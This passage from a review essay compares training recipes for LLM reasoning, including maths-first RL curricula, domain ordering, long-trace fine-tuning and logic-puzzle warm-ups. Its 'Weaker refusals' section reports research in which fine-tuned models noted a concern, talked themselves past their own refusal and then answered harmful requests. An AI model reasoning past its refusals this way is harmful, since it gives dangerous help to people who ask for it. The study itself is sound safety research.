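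Logic is the extreme case, with scores near zero after the cold start and still near zero after maths RL. Pang and colleagues call the effect of the mathematics stages on logic "latent" because the finished models beat direct RL on logic. The curves fit that explanation, but they would also fit if the gain came simply from more RL of any kind before the logic puzzles.

### Counting reasoning skills

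To test the mechanism, Pang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, tag the four skills in the models' reasoning. Subgoal setting appeared in nearly every answer from every model, so it can't explain differences in scores. Overall, the full recipe raised the frequency of the skills on both Qwen and Llama, as the hypothesis predicts.

But higher skill counts do not always come with higher scores. On table questions, the Qwen model with a cold start and no maths RL backtracked about as often as the full-recipe model, yet tables are the one domain where the cold start lowered Qwen's average. Pang and colleagues conclude that the cold start teaches a model to imitate the surface of careful reasoning, and that RL on the model's own answers makes the imitation useful. That is plausible, and it is also a reason to distrust the counts. A tag records that the model went back over a step,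 but not whether the step was wrong or the second attempt was better. Pang and colleagues do not report how often a model that backtracks reaches the right answer, which would be more informative.

### Practice, extra training and chance

All six evaluated domains were in joint RL, so every final score outside mathematics is for a domain the model trained on later, in some cases with tasks very close to the test. BoxNet and Knights and Knaves, two of the three logic benchmarks, come from a public library of puzzle generators that Pang and colleagues also used for training data. Training on other kinds of logic puzzle transferred little to these two. Guru-7B, an outside model whose RL covered such puzzles, scores 1.1% on BoxNet and 14.4% on Knights and Knaves, while Qwen3-4B under direct RL scores 83.9% and 65.9%.

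The comparison with outside models also provides little evidence about the recipe. Pang and colleagues stress that their 4-billion-parameter model consistently beats 7-billion-parameter models such as Guru-7B, but direct RL on Qwen3-4B, with no mathematics stage, already beats Guru-7B on 14 of the 16 benchmarks.

The comparison is weakest on the amount of training. The direct-RL model had only joint RL, while the full recipe added a supervised stage and a maths RL stage before it. Pang and colleagues give no step counts for any stage and describe no control with the same total training. If joint RL lasted equally long in each version, the full-recipe model was trained on far more problems. A fair control would give the direct-RL model extra joint RL, with as many additional sampled answers as the maths RL stage used.

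They also did not test one of the four possible combinations, maths RL followed by joint RL without a cold start. They conclude that both stages are necessary, but they removed the cold start only from a recipe that already lacked maths RL, so it remains unclear whether maths RL needs a cold start before it.

Pang and colleagues also did not report repeated runs or error bars. Yang and colleagues repeated each of their multi-domain runs with three random seeds, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The standard deviation of the average score was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6 points and at most 1.5, but it reached 8.2 on single benchmarks. If Pang and colleagues' runs vary about as much, their average gains of 2.6 to 5 points are probably not due to chance, but chance could easily explain the drops of about 2 points on individual table benchmarks.

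### Mathematics first with equal training

*Transferability for General Reasoning* contains something close to the missing control. Yang and colleagues took the maths-first schedule from *Reasoning Curriculum*, dropped the cold start, and compared it with a baseline that draws each batch from a randomly chosen domain. Both versions used the same data and the same compute on the same six domains. Average scores, in per cent, were:

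| Schedule | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | 17.8 | 22.2 |
| Random domain at each step | 31.8 | 29.2 |
| Mathematics, then the other domains | 32.0 | 29.7 |

With equal training, starting with mathematics gained 0.2 points on one model and 0.5 on the other. Qwen scored lower on the science benchmark GPQA under the maths-first schedule, at 25.8% against 30.0%.

The experiment suggests that most of the 3.6 and 4.5 points that Pang and colleagues gained from maths RL came from extra training rather than from its subject, but it isn't decisive. The runs were small, with 1,000 problems per domain, four answers per problem and fewer than 200 updates. The experiment also dropped mathematics after the first stage, whereas Pang and colleagues kept it in the joint mixture. If maths RL only works on a model that has already learned to write long traces, a test without a cold start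 would miss the effect.

Yang and colleagues also measured how much RL in each domain helps the others, and mathematics came out among the worst sources. RL on table questions raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, and the same amount of RL on mathematics raised them by 5.0. They explain the difference through gradients. The gradient $g_m$ of domain $m$ is the direction in which training on that domain changes the model's parameters. A small step of size $\eta$ in that direction changes the loss $\mathcal{L}_j$ of another domain $j$ by approximately

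$$\mathcal{L}_j(\theta - \eta\, g_m) - \mathcal{L}_j(\theta) \approx -\eta\, \langle g_m, g_j \rangle,$$

so the step helps domain $j$ if the two gradients point in similar directions and hurts it if they point in opposite ones. During training, the gradients for mathematics and code aligned weakly with those of the other domains, and often negatively. The gradient for tables aligned positively with those for simulation, science and logic.

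Like Pang and colleagues' hypothesis, their explanation starts from the large share of mathematics in pretraining, but it leads to the opposite advice. Because the model has already seen so much mathematics, they argue, more RL on it improves an already strong skill in ways that do not carry over to other subjects. They built a scheduler that favours domains whose gradients align with those of the other domains. It gave mathematics less than an equal share of training and beat random sampling by 2.1 points on each model.

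Neither account is proved. The alignments are small, with cosines of at most about 0.15 in absolute value, and the formula predicts only the immediate effect of one step. Pang and colleagues claim a delayed effect, in which maths RL makes a model better at learning code later even though its code score has dropped. A negative gradient alignment between maths and code would predict the drop, but not whether the code score later recovers.

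### Does the order of domains matter?

If mathematics were an especially good first subject, RL that takes one domain at a time should show it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, ran this kind of experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base, without a cold start, using 5,000 problems in each of four domains: mathematics, science, logic (Knights and Knaves) and a collection of 36 types of generated puzzle. They first ran RL on one domain at a time and tested the result on all four. The gains in points were:

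| RL on | Mathematics test | Science test (GPQA) | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

RL on any of the four subjects raised the mathematics score by at least 18 points, and logic puzzles raised it nearly as much as mathematics itself. This strongly supports the idea that pretrained models already have mathematical ability that RL can easily bring out. Training on mathematics does not seem to transfer unusually well to other subjects. It raised the science score less than logic or puzzles did, and it hardly changed the puzzle score.

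The figures are rough, as the four runs began with the same model but their mathematics scores at the first step ranged from 36.4% to 41.8%. The science scores began at 8% to 11%, far below the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA's four-option questions, so the untrained model must often have failed to give a readable answer. Mathematics RL raised the science score to 19.6%, still below guessing. Much of the apparent transfer to science may be the model learning to finish with an answer.

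A more relevant test of the maths-first hypothesis is whether training on mathematics first helps a model learn the next subject. It helped a little with science, where RL on mathematics and then science reached 40.8% on GPQA, against 38.3% for science alone. It didn't help with logic (87.8% against 88.1%) and seems to have slightly lowered puzzle scores (18.5% against 20.2%). In Pang and colleagues' runs, however, maths RL raised scores on every logic benchmark. Their models had a cold start and then trained on all the domains together, and either difference could matter.

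Reversing the order lowered the scores in both subjects. The model trained on mathematics and then science ended at 83.3% on mathematics and 40.8% on science, while the model trained on science and then mathematics ended at 77.8% and 25.4%. The second model learned science, but its science score fell to the level of guessing after it trained on mathematics. One possible cause is that RL on mathematics, where the answer is a number or an expression, undid the habit of choosing one of the listed options in science questions. Yang and colleagues say they have no mechanism to offer.

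They then trained on three domains in every possible order, once with puzzles as the third domain and once with logic. The scores are averages over the three domains, in per cent:

| Order of RL | Third domain: puzzles | Third domain: logic |
|---|---|---|
| All three mixed | 47.65 | 71.94 |
| Third, mathematics, science | 47.03 | 69.99 |
| Mathematics, third, science | 46.70 | 67.14 |
| Mathematics, science, third | 44.84 | 65.56 |
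| Third, science, mathematics | 43.29 | 62.65 |
| Science, third, mathematics | 42.78 | 61.52 |
| Science, mathematics, third | 41.38 | 56.34 |

The seven schedules rank in the same order in both columns, so the ranking is unlikely to be an accident of one run. Every sequence with mathematics before science beats every sequence with the reverse. Starting with mathematics has no such advantage, since the best sequence in each column starts with puzzles or logic. Mixing all the domains from the beginning gives the best average in both columns.

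So order matters when each stage drops the previous subjects, and the worst order scores almost 16 points lower than mixing. Pang and colleagues' recipe, mathematics followed by a mixture, avoids most of this risk because its last stage includes every subject. *When Domains Interact* did not test such a schedule, so it doesn't show whether the schedule would beat mixing throughout.

### Choosing an order in larger pipelines

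Six domains can be ordered in 720 ways, too many to try. *Omni-Thinker* (2025) estimates the best order from measurements of how training on each task changes accuracy on the others. The calculation assumes that these effects stay constant in the logarithm of accuracy regardless of what the model has since learned, an assumption the paper calls a toy approximation. The results on science and mathematics give some reason to doubt it, because the effect of mathematics training depended on whether the model already had science ability that it could lose.

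NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* applied RL one domain at a time on a much larger scale. After supervised training across many subjects, the models went through RL for human preferences, then instruction following, mathematics, code and software engineering, from general to specialised. Wang, Lee and colleagues found that later stages rarely harmed performance in earlier domains. They argue that RL resists forgetting because the model trains on its own answers, so old behaviour keeps appearing and survives as long as it still earns reward. The collapse of science scores under mathematics RL is a clear exception, but it happened in a base model with no supervised stage. A broad supervised stage may have helped protect the NVIDIA models, though neither team tested this.

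In the successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the original order by moving instruction following to the front. They wrote that the best order depends on how the particular model behaves, and found that a good order reduced forgetting without eliminating it. Some RL stages shortened the model's reasoning and could hurt its performance in mathematics. To recover the losses, they added a *distillation* stage, in which the model writes an answer and an earlier checkpoint that was stronger in that domain scores each token. For mathematics, the teacher was the checkpoint from the end of supervised training on millions of mathematics examples, before any RL. About 30 steps of distillation raised the model's score on the 2025 AIME from 89.9% to 92.0%, level with the teacher's.

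## What maths demonstrations teach before any reinforcement learning

Almost every experiment so far tests a model after at least some RL, which hides the direct effect of the demonstrations. Ren and colleagues trained base models on mathematics traces without any RL, then tested them on domains outside that training: code, science, general knowledge, instruction following and harmful requests. Qwen3-14B-Base, the model they studied most closely, gained about 20 points on graduate-level science and 17 on programming. These gains took eight passes through the data, and after one pass the model would have seemed to fail outside mathematics.

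### A dip, then a recovery

Ren and colleagues suspect that the experiments behind many researchers' view that supervised training memorises and RL generalises often used short answers, weak base models or too little training. They first repeated the single-pass protocol that Huan and colleagues used in 2025 to find limited transfer from mathematics, and got a similar result. The AIME score rose from 14.7% to 44.3%, but LiveCodeBench rose by only 4.7 points and GPQA-Diamond by 2.8, and IFEval fell by 9.9. With a learning rate one fifth as large, the LiveCodeBench score ended below the base model's and IFEval fell by almost 24 points.

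Their default run makes eight passes in batches of 256, which comes to 80 updates per pass and 640 in all. These are the scores along the way, in per cent, averaged over three runs with different random seeds:

| Updates | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | Tokens per GPQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 13.7 | 38.0 | 42.1 | 59.4 | 1,300 |
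| 20 | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 40 | 39.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 19,200 |
| 80 (one pass) | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 160 | 55.3 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 320 | 61.3 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 640 (eight passes) | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

Ren and colleagues call this pattern *dip and recovery*. Outside mathematics, scores collapse within the first 20 updates, return to roughly the base model's level by the end of the first pass or soon after, and then keep rising. At most checkpoints the three runs differ by one or two points, so the dip is not noise. The pattern also appeared, less cleanly in one case, in base models from other developers and when the learning rate stayed constant instead of decaying.

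The last column suggests that the model learned to start long traces before it learned to finish them. After 20 updates, it wrote 23 times as much per science question as before and answered fewer correctly. Its answers averaged 23,300 tokens and the evaluation cut them off at 32,768, so a large share probably hit the limit without reaching a conclusion and scored zero. Ren and colleagues show the same pattern on a geometry problem. After 40 updates, the model derived an equation it could not solve, noticed several times that it was stuck, and ran out of tokens. After 640, it made an arithmetic slip on the same problem, solved it again by a second method, saw that the two results disagreed, and corrected the faulty step.

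Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* by training Olmo3-7B, a base model from another developer, on long traces covering mathematics, code, instruction following and conversation. The models finished only 24% of their answers after one pass over the data and about 89% after 32 passes. The model scored 11.5% on GPQA after one pass over 51,200 examples, less than half the score expected from guessing, so it must often have given no answer.

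Part of the recovery outside mathematics therefore comes from the model learning to finish its answers. This can't fully explain the recovery for Qwen3-14B, because the base model already wrote short, complete answers to most science questions and the final model still scored about 20 points higher.

The dip matters for cold starts because many of them are short. On Ren and colleagues' schedule, the 25 updates in *SLAI T-Rex-V2* would end near the bottom of this curve, although a different model, batch size or learning rate could move the bottom. A low score at that point would be a poor guide to the finished model's performance, since RL gives unfinished answers no reward and can itself teach the model to stop. Long supervised training can also leave a model harder to improve with RL, so the curve doesn't justify making every cold start long.

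### Repeating a few examples or reading many once

Eight passes give a model both more updates and more repetition. To separate the two, Ren and colleagues fixed the number of updates at 640 and compared three schedules:

| Schedule | Examples processed | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 examples, one pass | 20,000 | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 59.8 |
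| 2,500 examples, eight passes | 20,000 | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
| 20,000 examples, eight passes | 160,000 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |

The runs in the first two rows processed the same amount of text in the same number of updates. Training eight times on 2,500 examples gave scores 13 points higher on both the AIME and GPQA than training once on 20,000. The run in the third row used larger batches and eight times as much computation, but gained only another three to six points.

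Kopiczko and colleagues took repetition much further. They kept training at 51,200 single-example updates and varied the schedule from one pass over 51,200 examples to 256 passes over 200. Olmo3-7B scored 12 to 26 points higher after 128 passes over 400 examples than after one pass over the full set. The gain is unlikely to be an artefact of tuning, since every run used the learning rate that worked best for the single-pass run. Improvement levelled off when the model could predict nearly every token of its training text. By then its loss on held-out traces had risen sharply, which normally indicates overfitting, but its benchmark scores had not fallen.

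A model can't learn much mathematics from 400 worked problems, let alone graduate chemistry. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the training brings out abilities the model acquired in pretraining, though they leave the exact mechanism as an open problem. Their test of broad factual knowledge is at least consistent with that suggestion. Repeating 200 examples and training on new ones both lowered the score somewhat, but repetition lowered it less.

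The number of training passes a model can take before its scores fall depends on the model. Qwen3-4B peaked after 8 passes, with an average of 29.1% across the AIME and GPQA, and dropped to 12.4% after 128. Ren and colleagues produced a similar collapse in their 14B model by doubling the learning rate, keeping it constant and training for 16 passes. The model's scores ended below the base model's, at 37.0% on the AIME and 30.9% on LiveCodeBench, and its answers grew longer again. Sixteen passes with a normal, decaying learning rate did not cause this collapse.

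### Procedure or subject matter

If a few hundred examples are enough, the useful content of a demonstration may lie in how it reasons, not in the mathematics it covers. Ren and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen3-14B-Base several kinds of training data, each about 20,000 examples, on the same schedule:

- *Long maths traces* are the default data, the checked traces from Qwen3-32B.
- *Maths without the reasoning* keeps the same problems and the same step-by-step final solutions, and deletes the exploratory trace that comes before them.
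- *Human maths solutions* answer the same problems with text from the NuminaMath collection. The solutions are short and uneven, and some skip steps.
- *Countdown traces* come from Qwen3-32B playing the arithmetic game of that name.
- *Long code traces* come from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, working on programming problems.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
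|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Long maths traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| Long code traces | 60.3 | 66.9 | 62.5 | 73.5 | 73.7 |
| Countdown traces | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 65.4 | 61.3 |
| Maths without the reasoning | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| Human maths solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |

(MMLU-Pro is a broad multiple-choice test that leans on knowledge. Ren and colleagues give the base model's GPQA score as 44.1% in this comparison and 41.8% elsewhere, so gains on that test are uncertain by a couple of points.)

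Deleting the exploratory trace removes nearly all of the benefit on the AIME and most of it on code and science, even though the model still trains on every problem and a correct solution. Countdown contains no algebra, geometry or science, but its traces are full of trial, error and checking, and training on them raised GPQA scores by 9 points and AIME scores by 27.

The comparison with code traces may be the most informative, though Ren and colleagues treat it mainly as a robustness check. Code traces produced 89% of the gain that mathematics traces did on AIME, and practically the same gain on GPQA. On LiveCodeBench, mathematics traces produced 60% of the gain that code traces did. So for this model, the subject of the demonstrations accounted for a modest part of the improvement, and most came from something that traces in both subjects share.

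They may share a set of reasoning procedures, as Ren and colleagues believe, or simply a tendency to write more before answering. Length alone doesn't explain the improvement. Halfway through the first pass, the model wrote 19,200 tokens per science question and did no better than the base model with 1,000, while the Countdown model did well with about 4,000. Ren and colleagues examined the extra tokens by counting phrases associated with backtracking and checking. During the recovery, correct answers contained more checking than wrong ones. By the end, the difference on science questions had nearly gone, with 6.1 such phrases per thousand tokens in correct answers and 5.3 in wrong ones. Like Pang and colleagues' skill counts, these figures only weakly support the idea that the model learned to verify.

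Countdown's advantage is also less general than it looks. On GPQA it beat maths without the reasoning for the 14B model, but for Qwen3-8B the order reversed (41.6% against 45.1%), and for InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker model, it reversed by a wide margin (25.3% against 35.7%). Knowledge-heavy questions favour the mathematics solutions even on the 14B model, as MMLU-Pro shows. Nor does the game itself carry the benefit. When Li and colleagues ran RL on CountDown, the code score of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed. The supervised traces come from a strong 32B reasoner, and they show its general habits along with its moves in the game, whereas RL leaves a model with only its own. (Work on Knights and Knaves puzzles as a warm-up starts from a similar idea.)

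Ren and colleagues attribute the last row of the table to data quality, which could mean several things. Correctness seems to matter less than one might expect. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B separately on maths traces from Qwen3-8B that reached the right answer and on traces that did not. After 16 passes over 400 examples, the model trained on wrong traces scored 40.0% on the 2024 AIME and 29.3% on GPQA, against 37.3% and 23.4% for the one trained on correct traces. Wrong traces may come from harder problems, which could offset their mistakes. The human solutions that hurt Qwen3-14B more likely did so because they are terse and skip steps than because they contain errors. If so, the usual check on the final answer removes the less harmful kind of bad example.

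### The same method or the same topic

Procedure and subject can be compared more sharply within mathematics. A developer who wants to improve a model at probability could train it on probability problems that use a different technique from the target problems, or on problems from another field that use the same technique. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, built a data set to find out which works better.

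One experiment crossed two topics, probability and combinatorics, with two solution methods, giving four sets of 500 problems each. *Invariant reasoning* means finding a quantity that stays the same while everything else changes. *Double counting* means counting one collection in two ways and setting the results equal. One set was held out as the test, for example probability problems solved with invariants. One copy of the model then trained on combinatorics problems solved with invariants (same method, different topic), and another trained on probability problems solved by double counting (same topic, different method).

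Each cell takes a turn as the test, which deals with an obvious objection. One set of training problems might simply be better than another. Suppose the accuracy of a model trained on cell $\sigma$ and tested on cell $\tau$ is

$$A(\sigma \to \tau) = \mu + u_\sigma + v_\tau + w_{\sigma,\tau},$$

where $\mu$ is a general average, $u_\sigma$ measures how good the training cell is overall, $v_\tau$ how easy the test cell is, and $w_{\sigma,\tau}$ how well the two suit each other. Subtracting the same-topic score from the same-method score on one test cell removes $v_\tau$. Over the full rotation every cell serves once as the same-method source and once as the same-topic source, so averaging removes $u_\sigma$ as well. What remains is the fit between source and target.

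Goudarzi and colleagues trained five base models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 450 examples at a time, with three random seeds. Training on the same method as the test problems beat training on the same topic by an average of 10.8 points, with a range of 8.2 to 16.2 across models. They repeated the experiment with 800 new problems that combined number theory and geometry with two other methods, and the margin was 14.3 points. *Complement* reasoning counts the unwanted cases and subtracts them, and *pigeonhole* reasoning uses the fact that if there are more objects than boxes, some box must hold at least two. Training on the same method did better in all 40 combinations of model and test cell.

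Same-topic training lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by an average of 6.3 points in the first experiment and 11.7 in the second, while the other four models gained a few points. When Goudarzi and colleagues raised the number of training examples from 150 to 450, the average gain over the base model grew from 9.7 to 13.3 points with same-method training but stayed near 2 with same-topic training. Similar wording can't explain the advantage of same-method training, because the same-topic problems were worded more like the test problems.

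The margin varies by method, however. In the second experiment it averages about 25 points when the test problems call for the pigeonhole principle and about 4 when they call for complements. Goudarzi and colleagues caution that a split like this can arise when the examples for one method are better training material, a problem the rotation corrects for in the average. Pigeonhole problems may also be solvable with a nearly fixed recipe, which a model could learn in number theory and apply in geometry without reasoning any better in general. Apart from Qwen, the models started with scores between 0 and 4%, so some of their improvement may come from learning to give an answer that the checker accepts.

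Another reason not to apply this result directly to cold starts is that the demonstrations were worked solutions without long exploratory traces. A "method" here is also a specific technique, such as double counting, while the habits that Pang and colleagues hoped to transfer, such as backtracking and verifying, are much more general. The experiment supports choosing mathematics demonstrations by the techniques they use, but it doesn't test whether those techniques help with code or science.

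### Weaker base models gain less

The results on Qwen3-14B overstate what mathematics traces do for smaller models. Ren and colleagues gave other base models the same traces and schedule, with these scores before and after training:

| Base model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 14.7 → 66.0 | 37.5 → 55.1 | 41.8 → 63.3 | 64.2 → 68.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0 → 47.7 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 37.5 → 48.5 | 54.8 → 56.6 |
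| Qwen3-4B | 11.0 → 30.7 | 20.6 → 24.4 | 14.6 → 37.9 | 49.2 → 47.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.7 → 5.0 | 9.1 → 7.0 | 14.3 → 9.4 | 35.0 → 33.7 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 1.7 → 16.7 | 17.6 → 26.0 | 20.9 → 41.4 | 51.1 → 46.9 |

The smallest model learned nothing useful on these four tests, not even in mathematics. At the end of training it was still writing about 28,000 tokens per science question. On one number theory problem it found the right candidates early, then repeated the same check dozens of times until it reached its length limit. It did improve on MMLU-Pro, from 22.0% to 33.7%, so the claim that its gains were marginal or negative on every benchmark is overstated. It did better when trained on short maths solutions without the reasoning, scoring 27.1% on GPQA, about three times its score after training on long traces.

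Ren and colleagues conclude that strong models learn the procedures in a trace, while weak ones copy its surface features. As evidence, they compared how well the trained 14B and 1.7B models predict the tokens of eleven long traces. They ranked words by how often the larger model predicted them much better, and the list included "therefore", "alternatively", "wait" and "check", which mark changes of direction in an argument. This fits their explanation but is only weak evidence for it, because common words would rank high on this count anyway and the list also includes mathematical terms such as "sqrt" and "digits".

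Model size is a poor guide to strength here. InternLM2.5-20B has more parameters than Qwen3-14B but began with far lower mathematics scores and ended well behind. The choice of teacher also matters. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces instead of Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-8B reached 42.1% on LiveCodeBench instead of 31.0%, and 55.0% on GPQA instead of 48.5%, with shorter answers. Ren and colleagues describe the differences between the two teachers as modest, but on code Qwen3-8B gained almost nothing from training on Qwen3-32B's traces and 13 points from training on DeepSeek-R1's. So the 8B model's weak transfer to code was partly due to the demonstrations used.

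Qwen3-4B and InternLM began below guessing level on GPQA, so some of their 20-point gains must come from learning to give a readable answer.

*Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) reports much worse transfer, with models fine-tuned on either mathematics or code failing on the other in every case. The models had different amounts of pretraining, and some had none. This makes the failure less surprising, because supervised training on mathematics can't bring out programming ability that a model never acquired. If demonstrations mostly draw on what a model learned in pretraining, models with less pretraining should transfer less, which fits both sets of results.

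### The same problems with reinforcement learning instead

For comparison, Ren and colleagues ran GRPO on the same base model with the same mathematics problems, batch size and number of updates. After supervised training, Qwen3-14B scored 66.0% on the AIME, 55.1% on LiveCodeBench and 63.3% on GPQA. After GRPO, it scored at best 19.7%, 44.0% and 51.2%. The two methods scored about the same on instruction following.

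This comparison is better evidence about speed than about which method generalises better, since only the supervised model had a 32B teacher's solutions to copy. Ren and colleagues did not equalise the total computation, and they warn that GRPO is sensitive to reward design. GRPO's five-point gain on the AIME is also small for RL, since R1-Zero improved much more in a run about sixteen times as long. Even so, the weak GRPO run raised code and science scores by several points without training on either, so transfer from mathematics also happens with RL.

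*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion by changing the supervised data. Training on a carefully mixed set of demonstrations worked substantially better than training on a set written entirely by a larger model, and supervised training generalised much better when it used as many correct solutions as RL did. If that holds widely, RL did better in earlier comparisons partly because it had more correct solutions to learn from.

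### Weaker refusals

The same training made the models more willing to help with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues tested them on HEx-PHI, a set of 300 such requests in ten prohibited categories, and had GPT-4.1 grade each response. Qwen3-14B fully complied with 20.0% of the requests before training, 53.7% after training on the long mathematics traces, and 23.3% after training on the same problems without the reasoning. The two other models they tested also became much less safe with the long traces and only slightly less safe without them.

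Nothing in the data concerned harmful subjects, so the change must somehow come from the long traces. The base models often refused in a sentence. After training, the models usually noted a concern, reasoned their way past it, for instance by deciding that the request was educational, and then answered with warnings attached. A keyword detector found such self-justification in 6.3% of the base model's responses, 31.0% after training without the reasoning, and 67.3% after training with it. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including its own refusals. If so, the loss of safety is a form of the same transfer that helps with science questions. The detector can't establish the cause, because it relies on fixed phrases and long responses have more chances to match them.

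A cold start on mathematics may leave a model with a safety problem when RL begins, and RL that rewards only correct answers does not reward fixing it. A developer who copies only the cold start and the RL on checkable problems would have to add something like the harmlessness reward in R1's final stage to address it.

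## Warming up on logic puzzles instead of mathematics

If mathematics demonstrations are useful because of the reasoning they show, a cold start should work without any mathematics. Ren and colleagues' results with Countdown traces suggested this, but they did not run RL afterwards. In *Warm Up Before You Train*, Shrestha, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned base models on long traces for one kind of logic puzzle, then ran RL on at most 100 questions from the subject they wanted to improve. They call the cold start a warm-up.

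### The puzzle and its traces

Knights and Knaves takes place on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The solver has to work out who is which. In one example, four inhabitants make these claims:

- Luke: Ella is a knave.
- Liam: Liam is a knight if and only if Luke is a knave.
- Matthew: Liam is a knave if and only if Ella is a knight.
- Ella: Matthew is not a knight.

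The solution starts with Liam's claim. If Liam is a knight, the claim is true, so Luke is a knave. If Liam is a knave, the claim is false, so exactly one half of it is true. The first half (Liam is a knight) is false, so the second half is true, and Luke is again a knave. Luke's claim is therefore false, so Ella is a knight. Her claim is then true, so Matthew is a knave. Matthew's claim is therefore false, and since Ella is a knight, Liam must be a knight too.

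The puzzle takes some care but no theorem, formula or software library, and a program can generate as many puzzles as a developer needs. Shrestha and colleagues used 4,500, with three to seven inhabitants each, and had the reasoning model QwQ-32B write the solutions. One trace concerns three islanders, one of whom says that Emily is either a knight or a knave, which is true of everybody. Within a few paragraphs, QwQ-32B concludes that all three are knights. It then writes that this seems too simple and that the puzzle may be meant to contain a knave, assumes the opposite several times to look for a contradiction, and finally goes through the cases one by one. Shrestha and colleagues wanted the models trained on these traces to pick up this behaviour, so they kept traces with wrong answers.

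### The supervised stage alone

After three passes through the traces, Qwen2.5-3B solved 81% of held-out puzzles, up from 19.4%. The table shows its scores on other tasks before and after this training, in per cent. MATH is a set of competition problems, and HumanEval+ is HumanEval with more tests for each program. Each score is an average over four attempts per question.

| Base model | MATH | HumanEval+ | MMLU-Pro |
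|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.8 → 54.0 | 32.5 → 47.8 | 29.2 → 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.6 → 77.4 | 64.3 → 67.3 | 52.7 → 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.2 → 65.2 | 8.8 → 5.5 | 18.3 → 27.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.6 → 28.7 | 5.3 → 13.8 | 21.1 → 23.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.8 → 25.2 | 13.1 → 17.1 | 23.0 → 33.9 |
| Olmo2-1B | 4.6 → 5.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 11.7 → 11.0 |

The 14B model's 77.4% on MATH comes close to the 80.2% that an earlier team reached with full-scale RL on mathematics. The weakest models were the exceptions. The 1.5B model, which specialises in mathematics and could hardly program to begin with, gained 24 points on MATH, but its code score fell. Olmo2-1B gained little on any test. Ren and colleagues likewise found that mathematics traces barely helped their smallest model.

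As with mathematics traces, some of these gains may come only from learning the answer format, because the puzzle and test prompts both require the final answer between tags.

Training on the puzzles alone doesn't seem to help on other tasks. As a control, Shrestha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on short solutions from Qwen2.5-32B, which is not a reasoning model. The 3B model quickly overfitted to Knights and Knaves, and its MATH score dropped from 43.8% to 11%. Long traces can also lead to overfitting. With a learning rate twenty times as high, the model risked specialising in the puzzles, so the method depends on a low learning rate as well as the right traces.

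Shrestha and colleagues also argue that their unfiltered puzzle traces match or beat s1K, a curated set of 1,000 long traces from many subjects. The evidence is mixed. On Qwen2.5-3B, training on the full puzzle set tied with s1K on MATH and beat it on code and MMLU-Pro, but the puzzle set is four and a half times as large. With only 1,000 puzzle traces, the model scored 51.8% on MATH and 35.1% on HumanEval+, below the 53.9% and 39.5% it reached with s1K, and stayed ahead only on MMLU-Pro (32.9% against 28.1%). On the 14B model, training on s1K lowered the code score from 64.3% to 24.3%, and a second set of training settings did little better. Ren and colleagues' 14B model collapsed similarly early in training on long traces and recovered with more updates, so the s1K runs may have stopped too early.

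Changing the teacher made less difference. Qwen2.5-3B reached 51.2% on MATH and 53.5% on HumanEval+ with traces from a 32B Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Shrestha and colleagues offer this as evidence that the method doesn't need a teacher and student from the same family, but the new teacher was still based on Qwen.

### Reinforcement learning on a hundred examples

Shrestha and colleagues ran the RL stage only on Qwen2.5-3B, because of its cost. They used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide the advantage by the standard deviation, and trained one copy of the model with the warm-up and one without. Scores in the subject of the RL, in per cent:

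| Subject of RL | Training questions | Without warm-up: before → after RL | With warm-up: before → after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 100 | 43.8 → 57.8 | 54.0 → 64.5 |
| Code (HumanEval+) | 50 | 32.5 → 56.8 | 47.8 → 61.8 |
| Physics (MMLU-Pro) | 100 | 24.4 → 33.6 | 34.4 → 41.6 |
| History (MMLU-Pro) | 100 | 24.9 → 39.7 | 30.0 → 35.7 |

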